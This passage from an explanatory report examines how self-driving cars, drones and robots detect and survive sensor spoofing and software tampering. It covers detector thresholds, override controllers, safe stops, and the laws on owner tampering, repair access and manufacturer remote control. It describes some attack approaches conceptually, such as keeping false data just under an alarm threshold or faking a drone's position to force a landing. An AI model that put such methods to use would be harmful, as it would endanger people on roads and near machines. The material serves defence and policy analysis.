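An attacker who keeps the false position just below the threshold can cause an error of almost 5 metres, more than the width of a lane, in the car with the fewest false alarms. Real sensors also produce large errors more often than a bell curve predicts, for instance when satellite signals bounce off buildings, so the real trade-off between false alarms and undetected errors is worse. A higher threshold also delays detection, as *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) explains.

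Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* that detectors be compared by how much damage an attacker can do undetected when each detector has the same false alarm rate. This is more informative than the share of attacks detected, because a detector can catch every attack in a test and still miss a smaller one designed to avoid it.

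Some experimental detectors still raise far more than one false alarm per million checks. Tsai and colleagues shone a laser at the depth camera of a small-scale self-driving car and trained software to recognise the effects. At the threshold they recommended, the software detected all 13,902 attack samples but also wrongly flagged 155 of 3,893 normal ones, or 3.98%. At ten checks a second, that would mean a false alarm every 2.5 seconds on average. The perfect detection rate is probably too optimistic, because the same type of model missed about 11% of attack samples in a broader test on several divisions of the data.

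Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to about one every 26 minutes if the errors were independent. Errors usually aren't independent, because low sun or a dirty lens can affect many consecutive readings.

### Continuing without a suspect sensor

Because most alarms will be false, a machine should normally start with a response that does little harm if there is no attack. It can ignore the suspect sensor and rely on the others, but often only for a short time. For example, if a car loses its satellite position and relies on an accelerometer with a constant error of 0.05 m/s², its position error after t seconds is ½ × 0.05 × t², which is about 0.6 metres after 5 seconds, 2.5 metres after 10 and 22.5 metres after 30. Lidar or a camera can slow or stop this growth if the surroundings have enough recognisable features.

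A machine can also replace false readings with predictions from a model of how it moves. In the tests in *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026), methods that relied on such predictions performed worse when attacks lasted a long time or affected several sensors. The tests used a simple simulation of a cart balancing a pole, so they don't show how quickly a real vehicle would become unsafe.

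An attacker may also want the machine to ignore a sensor. If the machine follows the majority of three sensors and two corrupted ones agree, it discards the only correct reading.

Slowing down helps with many kinds of attack because it shortens the braking distance and gives the car's software more time to gather evidence. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at half speed needs only a quarter of the distance to brake. Slowing also does little harm after a false alarm, as long as the traffic behind can adjust.

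A drone can't rely on slowing down, because it has to stay in the air. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, showed that a recovery method can prevent a crash but leave a drone flying unsafely. They gave a simulated drone an existing recovery method and told it to stay above 25 metres. When they corrupted its gyroscope, the recovery method kept it flying, but at only 15 metres, where it could have hit a building or a tree.

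Dash and colleagues' own system learned in simulation to obey such limits while under attack. It reconstructs the vehicle's likely state from past data and uses a trained neural network to choose commands. It recovered the drone or ground robot in 92% of attacks and prevented violations of the limits in 87.5%. In tests on real vehicles, it recovered them more than 90% of the time. It worked better as a backup that took over after an alarm than as the main controller, so it also depends on a good detector. The tests covered attacks on only one sensor at a time.

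### A simple controller that can override a complex one

Engineers can rarely prove that a large neural network will always act safely, but they can sometimes prove this for a controller that only brakes in a straight line. In a design called Simplex, which Bulusu lists among the standard defences, the complex controller normally drives the machine while a small program monitors it. The program switches to the simple controller just before the machine reaches a situation where the simple controller could no longer keep it safe.

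Suppose the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s² and takes 0.2 seconds to act. At speed v, it needs a distance of

0.2 × v + v² / (2 × 5)

to stop. This is 12 metres at 10 metres per second and 44 metres at 20. The program therefore has to take over if a car travelling at 10 metres per second comes within 12 metres of an obstacle, whatever the complex controller commands. This protects against a backdoor, a false instruction or a programming error in the complex controller.

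The override program doesn't protect against false sensor data that reaches both controllers. If an attacker makes an obstacle 11 metres away appear to be 20 metres away, the program doesn't intervene. The proof that the simple controller is safe assumes correct measurements, so the program needs at least one sensor that the attacker is unlikely to corrupt together with the others. A short-range radar connected only to the override program would be one option.

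A backup can keep the machine running. Tsai and colleagues' small car regularly compared the hash of its perception software with a stored reference. When the researchers altered the software, the car detected the change in 0.03 seconds, switched to a verified backup and restored the original files. It kept driving and stopped correctly at a stop sign. The 0.03-second delay comes from one recorded run, and a car that checks the hash only every five seconds could run altered software for almost that long before detecting it.

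### When stopping is dangerous

If the car can no longer drive safely, it may have to enter a safe state, usually a controlled stop in which it switches on its hazard lights, brakes gently and tries to leave the traffic lane. But a stationary car in a fast lane is an obstacle. A driver approaching at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², needs about 90 metres to stop. If the car ahead continues at 15 metres per second, the driver needs a gap of only about 23 metres to slow down behind it. Continuing slowly to the next exit may therefore be safer than stopping at once, provided the car still has enough reliable data to stay in its lane.

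Leaving the lane can be dangerous too. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. No attacker was involved. The software had misjudged the collision and carried out a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk.

The usual safe state for a drone is a landing. Dash and colleagues warn that the drone may land somewhere dangerous or fall into the attacker's hands. A thief who wants the drone or its cargo might therefore trigger the alarm on purpose.

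A cautious safe state can make an attack easier. To make a car brake for an object that isn't there, an attacker may have to fake a convincing object in both camera and lidar data. But if the car stops whenever those sensors disagree, the attacker only has to corrupt one of them. Xu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*, describe a similar weakness in drones, which an attacker can force to land by feeding them a false position inside a no-fly zone.

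In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stood still until someone removed the cones. This mostly caused inconvenience, but many stationary cars could block an ambulance. A jammer beside a busy road could have a similar effect if every passing car stopped when it lost its satellite signal.

Makers can limit this danger by matching the response to the evidence. Losing a satellite signal is common and easy to cause, so a car should be able to continue without one, perhaps more slowly. A hard stop makes sense only when the car may be about to hit something or can no longer control its movement. The car should also record the data that triggered the stop, so investigators can tell an attack from a fault.

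### An owner who can change the detector

The detectors described so far are meant to catch attackers outside the machine. An owner who controls its software could raise the alarm threshold, delete the detector or disable the controlled stop. Tsai and colleagues keep the reference hash in a "protected location", and Dash and colleagues assume that their recovery software runs in a trusted part of the machine. Both defences therefore depend on secure boot and protected hardware, which an owner can attack for as long as they have the machine.

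Owners can also deceive the detector without modifying it. They can reach every sensor and cable, so they aren't limited to corrupting fewer than half of the sensors. If an owner corrupts all the position sensors consistently, no calculation inside the machine can recover the true position. An owner who can read the control commands can also add the correct watermark to false data.

The detector still makes tampering harder. An owner who wants to fly a drone in a forbidden area might easily falsify its satellite position. If the drone also compares that position with its camera images and measured motion, the owner has to falsify those too, without making the drone unstable. This would stop many casual attempts, at least until someone sells a device that falsifies all three. Observers outside the machine, such as the other vehicles used in misbehaviour detection, are harder for an owner to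 corrupt.

As with plan checkers, frequent false alarms give even honest owners a reason to disable the detector. A cheaper replacement sensor may cause more false alarms, because its errors differ from those the detector was designed to handle. The maker could let owners switch off a faulty detector and have a separate protected controller limit the car's speed until the detector is repaired. Owners would then have less reason to break into the software, and the car would do less harm if its sensors really were giving false readings.

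## Laws on tampering, repair and remote control by the manufacturer

Most countries have separate laws on whether a maker must protect a machine's detectors from its owner and whether the owner may remove them. Product rules set out what makers must build and how they must maintain it, while copyright, traffic and environmental laws govern what owners and workshops may change. Few of these laws treat the maker as a possible attacker.

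### Duties of carmakers

UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a new vehicle type. The maker first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, which covers how the company identifies risks, tests its vehicles and responds to attacks. The certificate is valid for at most three years. The maker then applies for approval of each vehicle type, and an authority checks the risk assessment and tests some of the protections on a vehicle. The authority must refuse approval if the maker has not considered every threat on the UNECE list or has not tested its protections adequately.

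After the sale, the maker still has to watch for attacks on vehicles on the road, deal with serious flaws "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't set a number of days for that timeframe. It also requires makers to respect the privacy of owners and drivers when they analyse vehicle data, particularly their right to consent. An owner who has altered the car could therefore have a legitimate-looking reason to withhold the data that would reveal the change.

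These rules have covered all new vehicles in the European Union since 7 July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The United States does not apply them, and its road safety regulator publishes only voluntary cybersecurity guidance.

Regulation 155 places no duties on owners. It mentions physical tampering, such as replacing a sensor, but requires makers only to take measures to prevent and detect unauthorised access. It also leaves other laws on vehicle data and replacement parts in force, so a carmaker can't use it to avoid a law that gives independent workshops access. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under EU repair law, Fiat Chrysler could not cite security as grounds for making workshops register and connect to its server before they could fully use a car's diagnostic port.

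UN Regulation No. 156 requires makers to have a certified management system for software updates too. In an example from UL, a testing company, the maker gives approved steering software an identification number that refers to UN Regulation No. 79, which covers steering. If an update changes something the authority approved, the maker must get a new or extended approval and assign a new number. Inspectors can read the number through the diagnostic port, but this won't reveal tampering if the altered software can still report the approved number. If an update fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

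### EU rules for robots

Regulations 155 and 156 apply to road vehicles, so most robots come under other EU laws.

| Law | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machinery Regulation | Protect safety-related controls and software from corruption | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited flaws; build secure products and supply security updates | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 |
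| AI Act, for AI that performs a safety function in machinery | Make the AI system accurate, robust and secure | New rules under the Machinery Regulation due by 2 August 2028 |

Factory and warehouse robots generally count as machinery. According to EUROGIP, a French workplace safety organisation, they fall under an EU directive from 2006 until January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces it. Under the new regulation, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the control software must resist unauthorised changes, according to the testing company Nemko Digital. The machine must also record changes to safety-related software, whether legitimate or not. This record could help investigators find out what happened after an injury, though it doesn't stop an owner from changing the software.

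The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, including household robots, but not cars approved under the vehicle rules. Makers must already warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027 they will also need a process for receiving reports of flaws, and will generally have to provide security updates for at least five years. A company that ignored a researcher's warning, as Energize Lab did with its Eiliko robot, would then probably be breaking the law if it sold the robot in the EU.

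The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include resistance to poisoned training data and misleading inputs. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how these requirements reach robots. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that machinery no longer falls under the Act's full high-risk regime, and that the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. As of December 2026, the AI Act therefore doesn't yet require the maker of a warehouse robot to protect the robot's model against a backdoor. The existing wording also refers to "unauthorised third parties", which may not include an owner who retrains the model.

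### A drone that has to resist its pilot

The US rule on Remote ID expressly treats the user as a possible attacker. It requires most drones to broadcast their identity, position and speed, along with the position of the pilot's controller, so that people nearby can find out who is responsible. The Federal Aviation Administration has enforced the requirement since March 2024. A pilot who wants to fly illegally has a reason to turn the broadcast off, so makers must design it to reduce anyone's ability to tamper with it. A drone with built-in Remote ID must also test the equipment before take-off and stay on the ground if the test fails.

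The rule requires only resistance to tampering, since a drone that nobody can alter would be impossible to build. It also protects the equipment better than the information. Remote ID equipment that works properly will still broadcast a false position if it receives false satellite signals, just as a V2X unit does. The rule doesn't require messages to be digitally signed, so a transmitter on the ground can imitate a drone that doesn't exist.

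### Breaking a software lock in the United States

The main US law against breaking software locks is a copyright law, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998. It forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Because a car's software is copyrighted, owners could break the law by bypassing a software lock on their own car, even without copying the software.

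Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. The Librarian first exempted vehicle repair in 2015, and the current exemptions, granted in 2024, run until October 2027. Owners and workshops acting for them may bypass a lock if this is necessary to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify a vehicle. A newer exemption lets owners access and share the vehicle's operating data. Another protects security researchers who act in good faith on a lawfully acquired device and take care not to harm anyone.

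The repair exemption excludes programs that the owner accesses through a separate subscription, so it probably doesn't cover someone who unlocks a subscription feature without paying. It also doesn't excuse violations of other laws. For instance, an owner may bypass a lock to repair an emission control, but removing the control would still violate the Clean Air Act.

Section 1201 separately bans the sale of tools for breaking digital locks, and the Librarian of Congress can't grant exemptions from that ban. An owner may therefore have the right to bypass a lock but no legal way to buy the tool. The ban hinders honest repairs, but it also covers ready-made tampering products.

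In 2020, 75% of Massachusetts voters backed a law requiring carmakers to provide an open platform for repair data in cars that transmit data wirelessly. With the owner's permission, an independent workshop could read this data and send the car commands for maintenance and repair.

In June 2023 the federal road safety regulator told carmakers not to comply with the law. It warned that an attacker could use open remote access to command the steering or brakes of many cars at once. Two months later it said carmakers could comply by using a short-range link such as Bluetooth. An attacker would then have to be near each car, and a workshop would lose very little because the car is already there. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected the carmakers' lawsuit against the law, and they appealed.

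### Emissions tampering in 2026

Removing emission controls remains illegal in the United States, but the federal government has stopped treating it as a crime. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop cases over defeat devices, which are hardware or software that disables these controls. The order could affect more than a dozen pending cases and over 20 investigations, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. The order followed a new legal argument that altering a truck's emissions-monitoring software is only a civil offence. Career lawyers at the EPA disagreed in an internal memo.

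Reichley (2026) reports in *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* that President Trump pardoned nine people convicted of such offences in July. The civil ban and individual states' anti-tampering laws are still in force. According to *Freedom to Fix* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the EPA's policy implies that individuals who repair their own vehicles are not a priority, because the agency concentrates on companies and workshops. An owner who removes the controls is therefore still breaking federal law but probably runs little risk of a federal penalty. A later president could reverse the changes in enforcement, because they did not alter the statute.

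In July the EPA also proposed removing a software limit that discourages tampering. Many diesel trucks need a special fluid to clean their exhaust, and their software cuts engine power if the tank is empty. Truckers and farmers complain that a faulty sensor can also trigger the cut. Environmental groups objected to the proposal in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which calls the power cuts the main way of ensuring that trucks comply. They calculated that if 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution would cause 16,200 to 37,300 premature deaths between 2027 and 2055. The 2% is an assumption, but the estimate shows how a small share of altered machines can do widespread harm.

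### The case for locks

The usual argument for letting people do as they like with their property is weakest when other people bear the harm. An owner who alters a machine exposes bystanders to a risk they never agreed to. A pedestrian can't inspect an approaching car's braking software or choose to be on a different road. The next owner may not know the machine was altered.

Software also lets one skilled person alter many machines. One of the people pardoned in July had run a business that disabled pollution monitoring on trucks over the internet. The business took in $4.3 million in two years and charged up to $4,500 per truck, so it must have altered at least 950 trucks. The prosecutor said the altered trucks emitted 30 to 1,200 times as much pollution as legal ones. A similar service that altered cars' driving software could put hundreds of unsafe cars on the road before the first crash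 revealed the problem.

Locks also have an advantage over fines because they work without anyone having to detect the offence, whereas fines deter only owners who expect to be caught.

### The case against locks

A software lock can leave owners without repair when they need it. A farmer whose tractor stops during the harvest may have to wait days for an authorised dealer. When the electric carmaker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024, its customers' cars still relied on the company's software and servers. Repair also matters for safety, because an owner who can't afford the dealer may keep driving with a defect.

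Independent researchers need to get past locks as well. They found many of the flaws in the robots and cars described earlier, and copyright law won't deter criminals who look for the same flaws. Locks can also hide a manufacturer's misconduct. In July 2015 the EPA opposed a copyright exemption for vehicle software because it feared that owners would defeat their emission controls. Two months later it accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. Researchers had noticed the excess pollution by measuring exhaust on the road, which software locks didn't hinder, but the locks did make it harder to see how the cheating worked.

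Some makers may cite safety mainly to protect their repair business. In February 2026, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said that manufacturers had "misused" the Clean Air Act by falsely claiming that it prevented them from sharing repair tools, according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA issues guidance backing farmers ‘right-to-repair’ equipment*. In July, the EPA (2026) said more mildly that the anti-tampering law had "caused some confusion" about which tools makers could share. The agency's statements show that makers withheld tools, but not that they knew the legal reason was false.

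A case from Poland is more direct evidence. In 2023, researchers working for an independent workshop reported that software in Newag trains stopped the trains from running after they had stood at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied responsibility and sued the researchers. If their account is right, the software did nothing to protect passengers, and the researchers discovered it only by examining the code without Newag's permission.

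Both sides have strong evidence, but it mostly concerns different functions. The danger to bystanders justifies protecting a speed limiter or an emission control, but not locking a repair manual or a heated seat.

### Possible compromises

One compromise is to lock only the functions that affect safety. South Korea's law similarly forbids unauthorised software changes that could affect a car's safe operation. But it is not always obvious which functions affect safety. Charging software may seem harmless to alter, yet a wrong voltage limit can set a battery on fire. Manufacturers also have a reason to classify profitable features as safety features, so a regulator should decide which functions are locked.

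The car's design has to match that list. In the 2015 Jeep attack, the attackers used their control of the entertainment system to gain control of the brakes. Owners can safely be free to change a car's display only if nothing they install there can send commands to the driving ECUs. Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to secure any separate space they offer for aftermarket software, but it doesn't require them to offer one.

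Registered research access would let selected people bypass a manufacturer's locks. Under Tesla's *Product Security* policy, researchers can register themselves and a vehicle. If they follow the rules, Tesla promises not to sue them for circumventing its security and will try to restore the car's software if an experiment damages it. They must report any flaw that extends beyond the registered car, do so within seven days, and give Tesla a reasonable time to fix it before publishing.

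Tesla's scheme helps researchers who want to help the company, but it's a poor way to investigate the company, because Tesla decides whom to approve, limits which parts of the car they may study and can remove a car at any time. A researcher who wants to check whether the maker has withheld crash data needs a right that doesn't depend on the maker. The DMCA exemption provides one, though it has to be renewed every three years. An independent body could also run the register and require safe test sites, so that owners couldn't sign up just to drive an altered car on public roads.

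Recertification would allow an owner to change even a safety function if someone first shows that the result is safe. Emissions law already has a similar system. In July 2026 the EPA accepted a testing programme run by the Specialty Equipment Market Association, a trade body for makers of aftermarket parts, as evidence that a part doesn't worsen emissions. California has had its own approval process for 50 years, and a state spokesperson said that it takes 90 days on average, according to Arnold & Porter. One approval can cover every copy of a part, so individual owners don't have to pay for tests. A trade body has an interest in approving its members' products, but the EPA kept the right to examine possible violations itself.

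Driving software is much harder to recertify, because no short test measures safety in the way that an exhaust test measures pollution. If a system drives N kilometres without a crash, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than about

3 / N

times per kilometre. To show that it has fewer than one crash per million kilometres, someone would have to drive 3 million kilometres without any. An owner who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would need 200 years. A company with 50 test cars could do it in one year if each car covered 60,000 kilometres, but the maker's next update might change how the modification behaves and make the result out of date. Simulation can reduce the amount of driving if it is realistic enough.

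Recertification is therefore practical for replacement sensors, speed limiters and widely sold products, but hardly ever for one person's changes to a driving model. Similarly, under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to reassess its safety, but a private person who modifies a machine for their own use does not. For cars, France proposed amendments to Regulation 155 in early 2026 to cover vehicles transformed after approval, according to documents listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*.

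### When the danger comes from the maker's access

Stronger locks against tampering usually leave the manufacturer with more control over the cars. The remote channel that lets it repair every car within days could also disable every car if a thief stole the cryptographic keys, an employee misused them, or a government ordered the manufacturer to do it.

Remote disabling already works. In 2022 Russian forces took farm machines from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and later found that someone had locked them remotely. Few people would object to this use, but the same command would also disable the machine of a farmer who had fallen behind on payments or lived in a country under sanctions. Regulation 155's threat list includes dishonest staff and stolen signing keys, but not a manufacturer that sends harmful software on a government's orders.

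Governments are also asking for more remote access. China will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, according to *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* (Kong, 2026). These functions can help a regulator find a dangerous defect or stop an illegal modification. But the requirement also prevents makers from reducing the risks of remote access by leaving remote management out of these cars.

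Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested how much access manufacturers have to their buses. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes how it tested a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL inside a mountain, where rock blocked outside signals. The buses' cameras had no internet connection. But Yutong could reach the control system for its bus's battery and power supply over the mobile network, so in theory it could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive wireless updates. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and the platform's provider fixed them.

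Yutong denied that anyone could manipulate the steering, brakes or acceleration through its software, according to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025). This doesn't contradict Ruter's main finding, since a bus without power is useless whoever controls the steering. Yutong also said that it installs updates only with the operator's approval and that these updates don't affect vehicle control, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. But Ruter tested what Yutong's access would make possible, and the company's assurances about its own conduct offer little protection if an intruder or a government takes over that access.

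The test found no sign that Yutong had interfered with a bus, and it doesn't show that Chinese buses are unusually risky. A Danish review found no documented security gap specific to Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security*. The difference between Ruter's two buses came from remote updates, which makers in many countries use. The older VDL bus avoids the risk of remote updates, but a mechanic has to go to the bus to fix a flaw.

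Ruter kept remote updates. The Yutong bus has only one connection between the outside world and its critical systems, so Ruter could put a firewall there. It can cut the connection or delay an update to inspect it. Ruter expects this to become harder as buses gain more driver assistance and their systems become more closely connected.

A maker can also limit its own power by sending updates in stages. If it has 100,000 cars and updates 1,000 of them a day before the rest, a harmful update that somebody notices within that day affects only 1% of the fleet. The cars would have to enforce the delay, or an intruder on the server could skip it. An update designed to do damage later could still pass unnoticed. When an update repairs a flaw, the delay also leaves the other 99,000 cars exposed for an extra day.

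### US limits on Chinese and Russian vehicle software

The United States restricts who may supply software for cars because China or Russia might compel companies to share data or allow remote access to cars in the country, according to *Connected Vehicles*, a page from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Since 17 March 2026, makers generally may not sell cars there with connectivity or self-driving software from Chinese or Russian entities, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). They can apply for exceptions, and Ford has asked to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China, as AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports. Limits on hardware begin with the 2030 model year.

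The rule has considerable gaps. It covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it wouldn't apply to a full-size city bus like the one Ruter tested. It also exempts software written before 17 March 2026 if no Chinese or Russian affiliate has changed it since, according to Honigman's *Navigating New BIS Regulations*. Makers therefore don't have to rewrite old code, but any weakness already hidden in it can remain.

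Congress may go further. In early December 2026, lawmakers from both parties agreed on a bill that would ban vehicles and connected technology linked to China and other foreign adversaries, with the first bans taking effect in January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). The EU has no comparable ban, but in November more than a dozen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether cars from the Chinese maker BYD are a security threat (AsiaOne, 2026, *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars*).

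Such bans make it harder for the Chinese or Russian government to reach American cars through a supplier. They don't protect against a thief who steals an American maker's keys, or against an order from the US government. Limits on what any maker can do remotely would address all three cases. Ruter could impose such limits because it runs a large fleet and employs experts. A private owner who installed a similar firewall might lose warranty cover or break the law on unauthorised changes, and the maker's servers could hardly distinguish that car from one whose owner was hiding a modification.
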